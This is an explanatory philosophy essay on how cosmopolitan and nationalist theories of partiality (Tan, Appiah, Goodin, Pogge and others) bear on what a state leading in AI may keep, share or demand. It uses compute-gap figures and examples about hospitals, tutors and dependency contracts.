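# What moderate and rooted cosmopolitanism permit a state that leads in AI

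## Cosmopolitanism, national loyalty and the lead in AI

Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every human being is an ultimate unit of moral concern and counts equally, whatever their nationality. The name goes back to the ancient Cynics and Stoics, who coined the phrase "citizen of the cosmos". Modern cosmopolitans are also citizens of particular countries, so much of the debate is about whether people may care more about their compatriots than about strangers abroad, and whether a government may practise national partiality, which means favouring its own citizens and residents over people elsewhere.

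American companies have the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the largest computing site for running such models is also American. A government in that position has to decide how much of the technology to share, with whom and on what terms. The philosophers who shaped the debate over cosmopolitanism and national loyalty wrote mostly about wealth, foreign aid and culture, so what their views imply for AI has to be inferred.

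Thomas Pogge's handbook chapter *Cosmopolitanism* breaks the view into four commitments. First, persons are what ultimately matters, and nations matter only through their members. Second, each person counts in the same way, regardless of who they are. Third, everyone is included. Fourth, these commitments bind everyone, so a Kenyan's interests are a concern for Canadians as well as for Kenyans. None of this requires a world government. Pogge treats the call for a world state as a separate position, legal cosmopolitanism, and describes it as a fringe view. He also notes that someone can hold global institutions to an impartial standard and still deny that people and governments must be impartial in everything else they do. On this view, they may favour their own side under global rules that are fair to all.

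### From unlimited nationalism to strict impartiality

The main positions can be ordered roughly by how far they let national loyalty outweigh the claims of outsiders. At one end is the nationalist "who abandons all foreigners", a figure the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes as a foil. The Hoover Institution published a critical review of his 2006 book on cosmopolitanism.

David Miller, the best-known philosophical defender of nationality, takes a less extreme position. According to Kok-Chor Tan's survey essay in *Sovereign Justice* (2011), edited by Aurélio, De Angelis and Queiroz, Miller sees good reasons, related to the ideal of the nation-state, for putting the demands of national justice first when they conflict with those of global justice. But Miller also says that in such conflicts justice "features on both sides", which implies that foreigners have some claims.

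Appiah holds a view called rooted cosmopolitanism, which treats universal obligations and particular loyalties as permanent parts of a good life. In *Making Sense of Cosmopolitanism*, an interview with Yates (2009), Appiah gives the example of a Methodist who cares more about Methodists than about people in general. Appiah calls this "a permissible partiality", but says it does not entitle the Methodist to deny anyone else the liberty and rights that come with being human. Appiah also says that basic obligations to the distant poor, whatever they turn out to be, cannot "trump my concerns for my family, my friends, my country".

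Samuel Scheffler holds a similar view and supplied much of the vocabulary. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, reconstruct his argument in detail. Scheffler rejects as spurious a choice he calls "Nussbaum's dilemma", after the philosopher Martha Nussbaum: either devotion to the people close to us is an effective way of doing good for humanity at large, or we must suppose that those people are worth more than others. A mother can spend Saturday on her daughter's homework without believing that this is the best use of her time for humanity or that her daughter is worth more than other children. Their relationship is itself a reason to help. Scheffler's moderate cosmopolitanism accepts such reasons, for communities as well as families, provided that considerations of equality balance and constrain them.

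Abizadeh and Gilabert accept most of this but reject the idea that loyalty and equality are weighed against each other. On their account, a relationship can be valuable for its own sake but only under certain conditions, which come from the equal worth of persons. They think a loyalty that violates these conditions has no moral force, so equality does not need to outweigh it.

In *Justice without Borders* (2004), Tan argues that national loyalty has moral worth of its own, within limits set by the demands of global equality.

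Strong cosmopolitans, whom Scheffler calls "extreme", go further than Tan. They hold that special concern for compatriots is justified only so far as it serves everyone impartially. The standard example is Nussbaum in her writings of the 1990s, as Scheffler reads them. Robert Goodin is another. In his model, special duties are a way of dividing up the general duties that everyone has to everyone, much as each lifeguard on a beach is assigned a stretch of water. Strong cosmopolitans can support much of ordinary national government, since it may well be efficient for each state to look after its own residents. They disagree with the moderates when this division of labour stops serving people outside the state, because on their view nothing then justifies it.

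Strict impartiality of the kind Peter Singer defends is at the far end of the cosmopolitan range. According to the textbook chapter *Moral cosmopolitanism*, it implies that shared citizenship and distance make no difference in themselves to the duty to help, and that the rich must give until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as the harm they could prevent.

### Two senses of "moderate"

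Placing cosmopolitan views on a single line is convenient but slightly misleading, because writers use "moderate" in answer to two different questions. The usual source for the term is Scheffler (1999), *Conceptions of cosmopolitanism*, which is better known for distinguishing cosmopolitanism as a doctrine about justice from cosmopolitanism as a doctrine about culture and the self. Within each, Scheffler separates the more plausible versions from the less plausible by how they treat particular relationships and group ties. *Moral cosmopolitanism*, which draws on Scheffler, sets out the two questions that matter here.

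One disagreement among cosmopolitans is about why loyalties count. An extreme cosmopolitan thinks that every other moral principle, including patriotism, needs a justification in cosmopolitan terms. A cosmopolitan who is moderate about loyalty accepts that some principles without such a justification also have ultimate value.

The other question is how much justice demands across borders. An extreme cosmopolitan about justice thinks that every norm of justice that holds within a society also holds for the whole world. A moderate about justice accepts that, as a matter of justice, we may owe fellow members of our society things we do not owe outsiders. The same chapter uses "weak" and "strong" for a related contrast, between securing a decent life for everyone and pursuing equality beyond that point, so "strong cosmopolitanism" may mean either view when it appears elsewhere.

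A cosmopolitan can be moderate about loyalty while keeping the egalitarian demand, and Tan is the clearest example. The preface to *Justice without Borders* rejects two popular ways of reconciling cosmopolitanism with patriotism. Some cosmopolitans tolerate national commitments only where they serve cosmopolitan ends. Tan objects that this misses the moral worth that patriots find in those commitments. Others make room for patriotism by dropping the demand for equal concern worldwide, which Tan says gives up on global inequality, the main concern of many cosmopolitans. "Moderate cosmopolitanism" with no further label means moderation about loyalty, the view that ties to compatriots give reasons of their own, within limits set by what we owe to everyone.

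Much of the dispute over Appiah looks different once we separate the question of how much cosmopolitanism demands from the question of whether loyalty has weight of its own. The reviewer for the Hoover Institution argues that because resources are limited, a cosmopolitan has to put the foreign poor ahead of fellow citizens who are much better off. Appiah never asks for this, and the reviewer concludes that what remains is a "pallid version of cosmopolitanism that barely deserves the name". This is a serious objection to how little Appiah demands, but it doesn't show that loyalty has no weight of its own. Tan could consistently agree with the reviewer about the demands and with Appiah about loyalty.

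An official in a state that leads in AI might argue that loyalty to compatriots is a genuine moral reason, and that the state may therefore serve its own hospitals first. Appiah and Tan would both accept that loyalty is such a reason, but they would probably disagree about how much computing capacity the state may keep at home. By Tan's standard, the inequality itself would count against keeping most of it, whereas Appiah's demands seem to end once people elsewhere have what their basic entitlements require. The official therefore cannot justify the policy by loyalty alone, without also answering the question about justice.

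### Three things called "leading in AI"

When people say that a country leads in AI, they may mean that its companies have the best models, that it controls the chips and computing capacity on which models run, or that it has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The first two are AI leads in the ordinary sense, which others could still close or work around. In all three cases "the country" is shorthand, because companies own the models and most of the machines, and governments exert control over them through law, contracts and export licences.

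The lead in AI models is only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags include the time since each model's release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day each day since. Most of the flagship open models that Raschka lists since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, so the gap has neither closed nor widened much. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag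 for 2026 at four months.

Since the best closed models are American and the best open one is Chinese, these numbers also roughly indicate the gap between the two countries. The real gap could be smaller, because Chinese companies may have closed models better than Kimi, or larger, because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The gap in computing capacity is far greater. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. They put the site's total computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent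 interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. The interval gives a range of 3 to 12 per cent if the figure for Colossus 2 is treated as exact.

This compares only two sites, and national totals could look different. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Still, the figures for chip production also put the United States ahead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's output, counting both the number of chips and the power of each, is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They say American export controls cause much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up.

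The hardware gap also looks slower to close. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today. Smuggling would not narrow the gap much either. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

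Neither gap gives the leader a decisive advantage. A rival three months behind in models, or with a small fraction of the computers, can still refuse the leader's demands, retaliate, or find other suppliers and allies. Whether an AI lead could grow into a decisive advantage, and how fast, is a separate dispute.

### The fair share test and the domination test

Outsiders might make two different complaints against a state that leads in AI. One is that it fails the fair share test, meaning that it keeps more of a good than justice to outsiders allows. Most of the cosmopolitan literature, from Singer on famine to Tan on global equality, concerns some form of this complaint. Whether the complaint is justified depends heavily on how moderate one's cosmopolitanism about justice is.

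Other peoples might instead say that the leading state has uncontrolled power over them, meaning power that they cannot check, contest or escape without unbearable hardship. The domination test is whether a state's lead gives it such power. Appiah expresses a concern close to this one in the interview with Yates, where he rules out "wanting to settle things by coercion" for a cosmopolitan. The domination test goes further, because a people can be under another's uncontrolled power for years without anyone coercing them.

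Suppose a leading state supplies a poorer neighbour, at cost, with AI services for its hospitals, ports and tax office. The neighbour gets as much computing capacity per head as the leading state's own citizens, so even an egalitarian like Tan would have little objection to how capacity is shared. But the contract lets the leading state's trade ministry suspend the service for any reason at a day's notice, with no appeal to a court or arbitrator. The neighbour has almost no chips of its own, and moving to another supplier would take years. The ministry has never used the clause and may never do so, but the neighbour's diplomats think about it before every vote at the United Nations.

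This arrangement passes the fair share test but fails the domination test. A larger allocation on the same terms would deepen the neighbour's dependence, whereas better terms or a way out would reduce it. If the neighbour had enough chips to run a downloaded model three months behind the best, and could move its hospitals over within a few weeks, the ministry would lose most of the power its clause gives it. Even if the leading state then cut its supplies and kept far more computing capacity than any egalitarian could accept, the neighbour would be much freer than before, though it would have a complaint about its share.

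## Why a state may favour its own people

When outsiders complain that a leading state keeps too much, the usual answer is that governments exist to look after their own people. Philosophers have given several reasons for this view, and they don't all permit the same things. *Crisis Nationalism* (Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues, 2021), a paper prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic, sorts them into three groups. Favouring compatriots may be an efficient way of serving everyone, the state's institutions may create special duties among the people who live under them, or shared nationality may itself be a reason to favour compatriots. Appiah combines the last two ideas in his own way. The implications for AI drawn from each argument are again inferences.

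### States as assigned protectors

Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, begins with the odd fact that states must in some respects treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Under the traditional rules of international law, a government may conscript its citizens even when they live abroad, but not foreigners living within its borders. It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, at the expense of citizens downstream, but not one that flows into another country. American law then capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million, but Goodin points out that international law would not have recognised the cap if an accident in Detroit had harmed Canadians.

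If compatriots simply counted for more, these rules would be hard to explain. They make better sense if a country is a kind of club whose members accept burdens because they share the benefits. But Goodin thinks the club model gets the membership wrong. Guest workers contribute for years and often never receive the full benefits. People born with severe disabilities are full members, and most of us think they should be, even if they will always receive more than they contribute.

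Goodin's own explanation is the division of labour, which he illustrates with lifeguards and hospitals. Hospital patients do better with their own doctor than they would if every doctor divided their time equally among all the patients. Similarly, people do better when one particular state is responsible for them. The argument requires only two premises: everyone has duties to everyone else, and we fulfil those duties better when each person has an assigned protector. If both are true, a government should concentrate on its own citizens, even though they matter no more than anyone else.

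This kind of partiality is no longer justified where the system fails. If a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, all the hospital's doctors become responsible for that patient. Goodin argues that refugees, and anyone else whose own state cannot or will not protect them, are likewise the responsibility of all states together. He admits that this does not oblige any particular state to take them in. But he holds that a state does wrong if it presses its citizens' claims hard against people who have nobody to press theirs, and that a state with too few resources for its population has a claim to more. Since the world is full of such states, Goodin concludes that giving priority to compatriots is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

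McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, objects that this is the wrong sort of reason, since no parents could believe that they have special responsibilities to their children merely as a matter of administrative efficiency, or that a scheme better for children in general would release them from those responsibilities. The objection seems right about parents but much less clearly right about governments, whose special responsibilities may be explained fairly well by efficiency. A finance minister has never met most of the taxpayers, and if a town's residents agreed to come under another government that would serve them better, it is hard to see whom the old government would have betrayed. Goodin himself thinks that arguments from personal attachment apply "only very weakly, if at all" to shared nationality.

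Goodin's argument would let a leading state adapt AI models to its own hospitals and schools first, provided that other governments can do the same for their people. If a poor country cannot defend its power grid against AI-assisted attacks because it has neither good models nor the computers to run them, its people are like the patient on nobody's list, and the leading state shares with other capable states a duty to help them. As in the reactor example, a government might cap what AI companies owe its own citizens for accidents, but it could not fairly impose that cap on victims abroad.

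Goodin's model is less helpful on the domination test. Some critics tried to show that the model was absurd by suggesting that it would allow a poor state to volunteer to become a rich state's colony. Goodin replies that this would follow only if the poor state's citizens had no strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power served them instead of exploiting them. So if a leading state ran a neighbour's hospitals and tax office through its AI systems, and ran them well, the case against the arrangement would depend on how much weight to give the neighbour's interest in running its own affairs. Anyone who thinks uncontrolled power is wrong even when it is used competently and kindly will want a firmer objection.

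### Shared laws and shared work

A different defence rests on state coercion. Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, argues that a liberal theory can be impartial across the whole world and still apply some principles of distribution only within a country. A state forces its residents to pay taxes and obey its rules about property and contracts. Because this restricts their autonomy, the state has to justify it to each of them, including the worst off, who could reasonably accept the system only if it limited inequality. No comparable legal authority governs the world. On this view, we owe foreigners help with their basic needs, but the gap between their wealth and ours is not in itself unjust.

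Thomas Nagel's version, which adds that a state acts in its citizens' name, is examined at length in Tan's *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* (2006). The state holds citizens responsible for laws they had little choice about and asks them to help uphold those laws, so they may ask why they should accept the resulting inequalities. A would-be immigrant turned back by border guards also faces force, but nobody asks him to uphold the immigration law as his own, and Nagel thinks the law need only respect his basic human rights. *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarises the view as holding that human rights apply to everyone, while economic and social rights apply only within states.

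Andrea Sangiovanni bases the case for favouring a state's own people on cooperation rather than coercion. As Beaton and colleagues explain his argument, success in business depends on roads, courts, schools and an orderly market, and the fellow members of society who pay for and maintain these deserve a fair return. The argument fits AI companies fairly well, because they need electricity, trained engineers and enforceable contracts. The people who sustain these at home therefore seem to have a claim on the profits that people elsewhere lack.

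But trade and property rules also bind people across borders. Tan lists trade law, patents, rules on resources from international waters, and each state's ownership of what lies under its soil. People in poor countries cannot opt out of these rules, which limit what they can do with their lives much as domestic law does. If coercion at home requires limits on inequality, Tan sees no reason why coercion across borders should not. An AI company also relies on these rules when it sells abroad and expects foreign courts to respect its property.

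Nagel can reply that nobody makes international rules in the name of the world's people as individuals. Tan answers with the example of a village that stretches a net across a river to catch more fish. Enough fish slip through for the village downstream to survive, but its people now have to work longer for the same catch. The net violates none of their basic rights, and nobody put it up in their name, so on Nagel's view they seem to have no standing to ask for a justification. Tan finds this hard to believe, and so will most readers, though he calls his reply tentative. He concedes that foreigners have little ground for complaint if a law merely gives them a worse deal than citizens get and leaves them no worse off than they would be without it.

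A government that pays for AI tutors only in its own schools favours its own children over foreign ones, but it doesn't make the foreign children worse off. If the same government forbids factories in other countries to sell chips to a poor state, it leaves that state worse off than it would be without the ban. By Tan's reasoning, the people there can demand a justification. Nagel would apparently ask only whether the ban leaves their basic rights intact.

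The institutional argument can also count against a leading state, because it assumes that a government lacks the kind of power over foreigners that it has over its citizens. Tan suggests that an agent has dominion over people if it can lawfully and significantly affect their options in life. The trade ministry that could suspend its neighbour's AI services at a day's notice comes close to having such dominion, and its government would then owe the neighbour's people more than the institutional argument first seemed to imply. Nagel could reply that the ministry never asks foreign patients to regard its rules as their own. That might excuse the government from treating them as equals in distribution, but it would hardly answer their complaint that they have no say in how it uses its power over them.

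### Ties that count in themselves

Scheffler's example of the mother and her daughter rests on the general argument that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a reason to treat the other person differently. He calls it "pathological" to value personal relationships only as a means to something else. Tan adds that someone who did so would be a false friend, liable to leave you "high and dry" once the friendship stopped serving its purpose.

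David Miller extends the argument to nations. In a passage that Beaton and colleagues quote, he describes nations as communities whose members "see themselves" as owing one another more aid than they owe people in general. He holds that this sense of special obligation is part of sharing a nationality, just as loyalty is part of friendship.

The main doubt is whether nations are enough like friendships to justify partiality in the same way. Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether national partiality is more like favouring one's family, which most people think is a duty, or more like favouring one's race, which most people condemn. McMahan thinks it lies somewhere between. Nearly all of a person's compatriots are strangers, so they are joined mainly by what they share, such as a language, a history or a set of customs and values.

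Having something in common may not be much of a reason to favour someone. McMahan cites experiments in which people were told, sometimes falsely, that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. That was enough to make them favour other members of the group, so warm feelings towards compatriots are weak evidence that nationality matters morally. Shared values are a more plausible reason, but some compatriots don't hold them and many foreigners do. McMahan also imagines two philosophers who both prize rational argument. Perhaps they are permitted to favour each other a little, but their shared value can't give them a duty to, because either could escape the duty by converting to mysticism.

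McMahan concludes that similarity among compatriots could at most permit some partiality, not require it. He thinks reciprocity and gratitude are more promising sources of special duties among compatriots. If he is right, the relational argument, once repaired, looks much like Sangiovanni's.

A leading state could use Miller's argument to justify projects that the other defences support only weakly, such as an AI model trained on the nation's literature and legal history, built before the state spends anything on similar models for other countries. If McMahan is right about similarity, a shared culture would permit such a project without giving citizens any right to demand it. But McMahan takes seriously only nationalism that grants every people the same right to value its nation and govern itself. A state that defends its AI policy by appealing to nationality must therefore accept that its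 neighbours have an equally strong interest in running their own affairs. It cannot consistently dismiss their complaint about dependence, even when it has been generous with computing capacity.

### Appiah on morality, ethics and the nation

Goodin retells a story from William Godwin, an eighteenth-century philosopher. Your house is on fire, and you can save either a great public benefactor or your own mother. Godwin thought you should save the benefactor, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" that could justify saving your mother instead. In *The Ethics of Identity*, Appiah (2005) replies that the pronoun is indeed "magical", and that anyone wholly immune to it would strike us as a monster.

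The joke relies on a distinction that Appiah takes from the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Avishai Margalit. We have moral obligations to any person, simply because they are a person. Ethical obligations arise from our "thick" relations, which are those with people who share a past or an identity with us, and they concern what kind of life is good for us to lead. The prohibition on killing is moral, and one either keeps it or breaks it. Honouring one's parents is ethical and comes in degrees, so a man can be "a so-so son" without doing anything morally wrong.

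A moral wrong such as genocide would be wrong even if every society practised it, but ethical obligations depend on people continuing to care. Appiah writes that in the Akan region of Ghana, the same word covers siblings and maternal cousins, and people feel strong obligations to both. If family customs changed and people stopped feeling this way, the obligations would change too.

This does not make ethical obligations optional, since nobody chooses to be their mother's child. Moral obligations rule out serious wrongs, but they do not always come first. Appiah thinks that an architect who is about to win a competition with a design she has worked on for years may miss a lunch date, and even speed, to deliver the model on time. He offers no formula for such conflicts, so a government could not use his theory to work out exactly how much it may keep.

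Appiah defends partiality by arguing that relationships are among the most important goods in human life, and that many of them could not exist unless the people in them favoured one another. If it is good that there are friendships, it must be acceptable for friends to put each other first. He recognises that this does not yet justify favouring a nation, where most members never meet, and he describes the nationalist's partiality as "thinner than blood". He therefore adds that people build their lives partly out of identities they share with strangers, as Catholics, mathematicians or Ghanaians. What fellow members do can make them proud or ashamed, and the identity gives them reasons to act. Byron, who sailed to Greece to join its rebellion against the Turks, felt such a tie to a nation he wasn't born into.

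Appiah developed these ideas partly in answer to Nussbaum, who urged readers in *For Love of Country* (1996) to think of themselves first as citizens of the world. He replied in *Cosmopolitan Patriots* (1996). Nussbaum allowed extra concern for one's own country, mainly because she thought looking after what is near is the only sensible way to do good. In the later book, Appiah compares her view with that of Giuseppe Mazzini, the Italian nationalist, who told workers that their first duties were to humanity and that their country was the lever through which they could serve it. Appiah thinks both treat the nation as a tool. His own father told his children to be citizens of the world, but was also loyal to Ghana, to the Asante and to his clan. Appiah says such loyalty could never be a calculation about how best to improve the world.

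Nussbaum also argued that birthplace is an accident, since anyone might have been born in any nation, and that it should not be a barrier between people. Appiah replies that whether a fact about you is accidental has little bearing on whether it matters morally. On a common philosophical view, a man could not have existed without his particular mother, although she could have existed without him. Yet nobody thinks this difference affects what they owe each other. Appiah also points out that much of what we care about most, including our families and political causes, comes to us by accident.

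This succeeds as a defence of loyalty, but it does less to answer another worry, that birthplace largely decides how well people live. Tan, following John Rawls, says that where someone is born is neither just nor unjust, but that institutions can be unjust if they turn it into a disadvantage. A sick child in a poor country may have grounds for complaint if patents and trade rules put an AI diagnosis out of her reach because of where she was born, though not because people in the leading state love their homeland.

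Nussbaum also argued that if we let something as arbitrary as a national boundary shape our thinking, we lose any principled way of asking citizens to unite across ethnicity, class and gender. Appiah responds by separating the nation from the state. A nation is an imagined community of shared traditions or ancestry whose members want political expression. It is arbitrary in the old sense of depending on people's will, and it matters because people care about it, as they do about football and opera. A state matters whether or not anyone cares about it, because it coerces people, and coercion always needs a justification. Many people in postcolonial countries feel nothing for their state, but it still has to justify coercing them. So for Appiah fellow citizenship isn't arbitrary, even though nationhood is.

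The distinction suggests that a leading state has a stronger argument for favouring its own people when it appeals to what it owes those it taxes and polices than when it appeals to national greatness. If a minister wants to keep computing capacity at home for the sake of national greatness, Appiah would presumably treat that wish like a public passion for opera, which a government should take into account but may sometimes refuse. The minister also cannot simply favour citizens as a person favours friends, because Appiah holds that equal concern is an ideal for political institutions and that individuals may be more partial.

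He also thinks that a legitimate government may settle things by decree at home, but that dealings between states depend on listening and talking. On this view, a leading state that threatened to cut off AI services to dictate another country's laws would be treating foreigners as its subjects, however large its share of computing capacity.

### One health budget

Suppose a government taxes its AI companies heavily and spends all the revenue on its own citizens' health care. For Goodin, each state may look after its own citizens as long as other governments can treat theirs. But if clinics across the border have no antibiotics, he would find it hard to defend spending the money on shorter waits for minor operations at home.

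Blake, Nagel and Sangiovanni give the budget stronger support. Citizens obey the laws and maintain the institutions on which the companies rely, and if an AI boom made a few people very rich, the others could ask why they should put up with it. Public health care would be part of a good answer. But foreign residents also obey the laws and pay taxes, so this defence doesn't support a scheme that covers only citizens. Miller's argument could include a citizen who moved abroad decades ago and still feels part of the nation, but it gives less support for covering a foreign nurse who arrived last year. Appiah could use both kinds of reason. The state must justify itself to everyone it coerces, including the nurse, while national feeling helps to explain why citizens want to spend the money on one another.

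These reasons for favouring compatriots don't establish how much of the revenue was the state's to spend. Much of it may come from customers abroad, under patent and trade rules that those customers had little part in writing. Tan argues that compatriots must know what they rightly own before they share it among themselves, and he thinks they cannot know this without working out what they owe to everyone else.

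Building hospitals at home gives the government no power over anyone abroad, so the spending raises no problem under the domination test. The source of the money might raise one if the companies' foreign customers include governments as dependent as the neighbour with the one-day contract. Even if the leading state sent half the revenue back to those governments as medical aid, they would still be unable to refuse its terms.

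## What limits national partiality

The philosophers who defend national partiality also accept limits on it, but they disagree about how the limits work. Tan thinks a people may favour its own members, but only with the share that justice entitles it to. Appiah thinks we have to weigh moral demands against national loyalties case by case, although a grave enough moral demand always outweighs them. The two rules tend to agree in extreme cases and differ in ordinary ones, which include many of the decisions a state that leads in AI must make. The applications to AI are again inferences.

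### Fair shares first

In his survey essay in the volume edited by Aurélio and colleagues, Tan compares a people to a private association inside a single country. A housing cooperative, for example, may have its own rules for dividing money among its members. But the members can't know how much there is to divide until they have paid the cooperative's taxes and met its other obligations to the rest of society. If they shared out the tax money, they would be giving one another something that wasn't theirs, however fair their rules. Tan argues that a people must likewise settle what it owes to everyone else before it divides resources among its own members.

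David Miller rejects the comparison between nations and private pursuits because he thinks private pursuits have no claims of justice of their own. Tan replies that private associations have their own internal justice too. A cooperative that has promised its oldest members a larger payout might wrong them by breaking the promise, but it still may not use tax money to keep it. Tan's reply seems right, but it shows only that one claim of justice can be subordinate to another. It doesn't show that a nation is related to the world as a cooperative is to a state. Blake and Nagel deny that justice requires equality across borders, so only people who already believe that nations have fair shares will accept Tan's priority rule.

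The rule requires a state only to do its part, not to meet every need in the world before it opens a library. Tan thinks this leaves "ample space" for national projects. He also assumes moderate scarcity. If two peoples had only enough between them to meet the basic needs of one, the priority of global justice would lapse and each could plausibly save its own. A leading state could seldom appeal to that exception to keep computing capacity at home, because hardly anyone's survival depends on its companies and universities getting the extra capacity they may want.

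The two easier reconciliations that Tan rejects have further problems. If loyalty is only a means to global goals, our approval of it is "precariously contingent", as Pogge says of love of family. We would have to change our attachments if a different pattern would serve the world better. Pogge thinks the basic rights of children generally would be better served if affluent parents were much less partial to their own, because so many children lack food and medicine. Similarly, a government that defended its national AI programme purely as a service to humanity would have to close it as soon as someone showed that the same chips could do more good abroad.

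The other reconciliation asks only that everyone reach a decent minimum, but Pogge doubts that we could accept a world as fully just if the gap between rich and poor kept growing, even if everyone's human rights were fulfilled. AI could help produce such a world, where every country had working clinics and schools but nearly all the new income went to people in two or three states. This would satisfy someone who asked only for a minimum, but Tan would object to it.

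### Appiah's weighing

Appiah rejects the idea that we must satisfy every moral obligation before we attend to our loyalties. He attributes something like this idea to defenders of "moderate patriotism", and it is close to Tan's view. Appiah says moral obligations "must discipline ethical ones", but a strict hierarchy would require the architect in one of his examples to keep her lunch date, obey the speed limit and lose a competition. He thinks only "the most unattractive sort of moralism" would automatically reproach her for choosing the competition.

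The example is persuasive because little is at stake morally when a friend has to eat lunch alone. The speeding is more serious, and most of us would change our minds about it if her route ran past a school at closing time. Appiah concedes that moral concerns "of significant magnitude" simply rule out some ethical obligations, so he grants that the idea of a hierarchy has some merit. But he denies that it can guide us in finer-grained cases, and he doesn't say how grave a concern must be to rule out an ethical obligation rather than be weighed against it.

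It is also doubtful how far the example applies to governments. The architect has spent years of her own life on the design, and the friend she lets down will probably forgive her. A minister who diverts money promised to foreign clinics is spending public funds on other people's project, and the patients are not friends who might forgive the minister. The example might excuse a leading state for paying its dues to an international AI body a month late so that it could finish a national project on time, but it would not excuse much more.

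Appiah also thinks that people who regularly do more for others than they have to can acquire a moral responsibility to continue if the others come to depend on it. This could heavily constrain a leading state. Suppose a state has given a neighbour's hospitals free use of a diagnostic AI system for ten years, and the hospitals have stopped training radiologists. The state can no longer withdraw the service whenever it likes, as it could with a gift. If we looked only at shares, a state that had always given more than it owed could apparently stop at any time.

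### Tutors at home or clinics abroad

Suppose a leading state raises $10 billion a year by taxing its AI companies. It could subsidise AI tutors for its own schoolchildren, most of whom would learn somewhat faster. Or it could fund a basic AI health service in poor countries, which would save many lives by helping nurses diagnose pneumonia and tuberculosis in places that have no doctor.

Under Tan's rule, the government must first find out how much of the $10 billion is its own. Suppose justice requires the state to contribute $4 billion a year to people elsewhere. If it already does so in other ways, it may spend the whole $10 billion on tutors, even though the clinics would do more good. If it contributes only $1 billion, it owes another $3 billion and may spend only $7 billion on tutors. The patients' urgent need affects the answer only by helping to determine the fair contribution.

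Appiah would first consider that children are dying of treatable illnesses, a grave moral concern that it is hard to believe faster progress in algebra could outweigh. But he also says that our basic obligations to the distant poor cannot override our concern for our own country. He would presumably expect the state to join other rich states in paying for a basic service, and let it spend the rest on tutors. Its share of the service might cost more or less than $3 billion.

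The two rules diverge more clearly once the emergency is over. Suppose every clinic already has a reliable diagnostic system, more money would buy only a slightly better one, and the state is still $3 billion short of its fair contribution. Tan would say the $3 billion still belongs to other people. Appiah would probably let the state fund the tutors first. Suppose instead that the state has paid its full $4 billion, other rich states have paid nothing, and the clinics are about to close. The state has done its part by Tan's standard, although he might recognise a further humanitarian duty. Appiah could more easily ask it to pay more, because the resulting deaths are just as grave whoever failed to pay.

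Tan's rule would be easier to audit than Appiah's view if there were agreement on the $4 billion figure. Appiah's view requires no such figure, but it leaves the government to judge whether its own partiality is justified. A finance ministry weighing its own voters' children against strangers abroad will tend to find reasons to favour the voters.

### Following the rules and rewriting them

Tan and Appiah disagree about what a state may do with its advantages, while Pogge is more concerned with the international rules that help to create them. *The bounds of nationalism* (Pogge 1996) distinguishes two priorities that nationalists claim. Under "common nationalism", citizens and governments may care more about the survival and flourishing of their own state, culture and compatriots than about those of others. Under "lofty nationalism", they may care more about justice at home, and about wrongs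 done to compatriots, than about injustice abroad. Pogge argues that both priorities have a limited scope and that neither justifies existing international inequalities.

As part of his case, Pogge attacks "explanatory nationalism", the view that each country's poverty and oppression result from its own bad institutions, incompetent policies and corrupt elites. If these were the whole explanation, rich states would be bystanders who could choose whether to help. In his later chapter on cosmopolitanism, Pogge argues that rich states also design and impose international rules that foreseeably keep people poor. His examples include tariffs and farm subsidies that world trade rules permit, and patents that prevent the sale of cheap generic medicines.

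The limit Pogge proposes on national partiality depends on the role people are acting in. A mother may want the best schools and jobs for her children. But when she judges affirmative action as a citizen, we expect her not to be swayed by her own children's sex or skin colour. Pogge thinks that people who shape international rules should likewise set aside their national loyalties and consider everyone the rules affect. Once fair rules are in place, he thinks they may favour their own country again.

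Negotiations over mining the deep seabed show what Pogge objects to. *The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*, McCoy's case study based largely on one of Pogge's books, describes how the 1982 convention declared the minerals under international waters to be the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies were to share their technology and profits, with particular regard for developing countries. The Clinton administration then secured a new agreement that overrode these terms, freeing companies from sharing technology and greatly reducing the profits they had to share. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the governing council and allowed a few industrialised states acting together to block decisions. According to McCoy, the United States won these concessions by threatening to start a rival scheme with a few like-minded countries. Poor countries had the most to lose from being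 shut out, and their governments went along.

McCoy's account is one-sided. The American government said that the original terms would have impeded access to the minerals, and if nobody had mined them there would have been no profits to share. But the threat worked because the United States and its allies had the money and technology to go ahead without everyone else. A state that leads in AI could make the same threat in negotiations over chips, safety standards or payment for training data. By Pogge's standard, this would be wrong even if the state's companies followed all the resulting rules. Poorer states could lose on both tests, because they would get less of the benefit and have little say over the terms.

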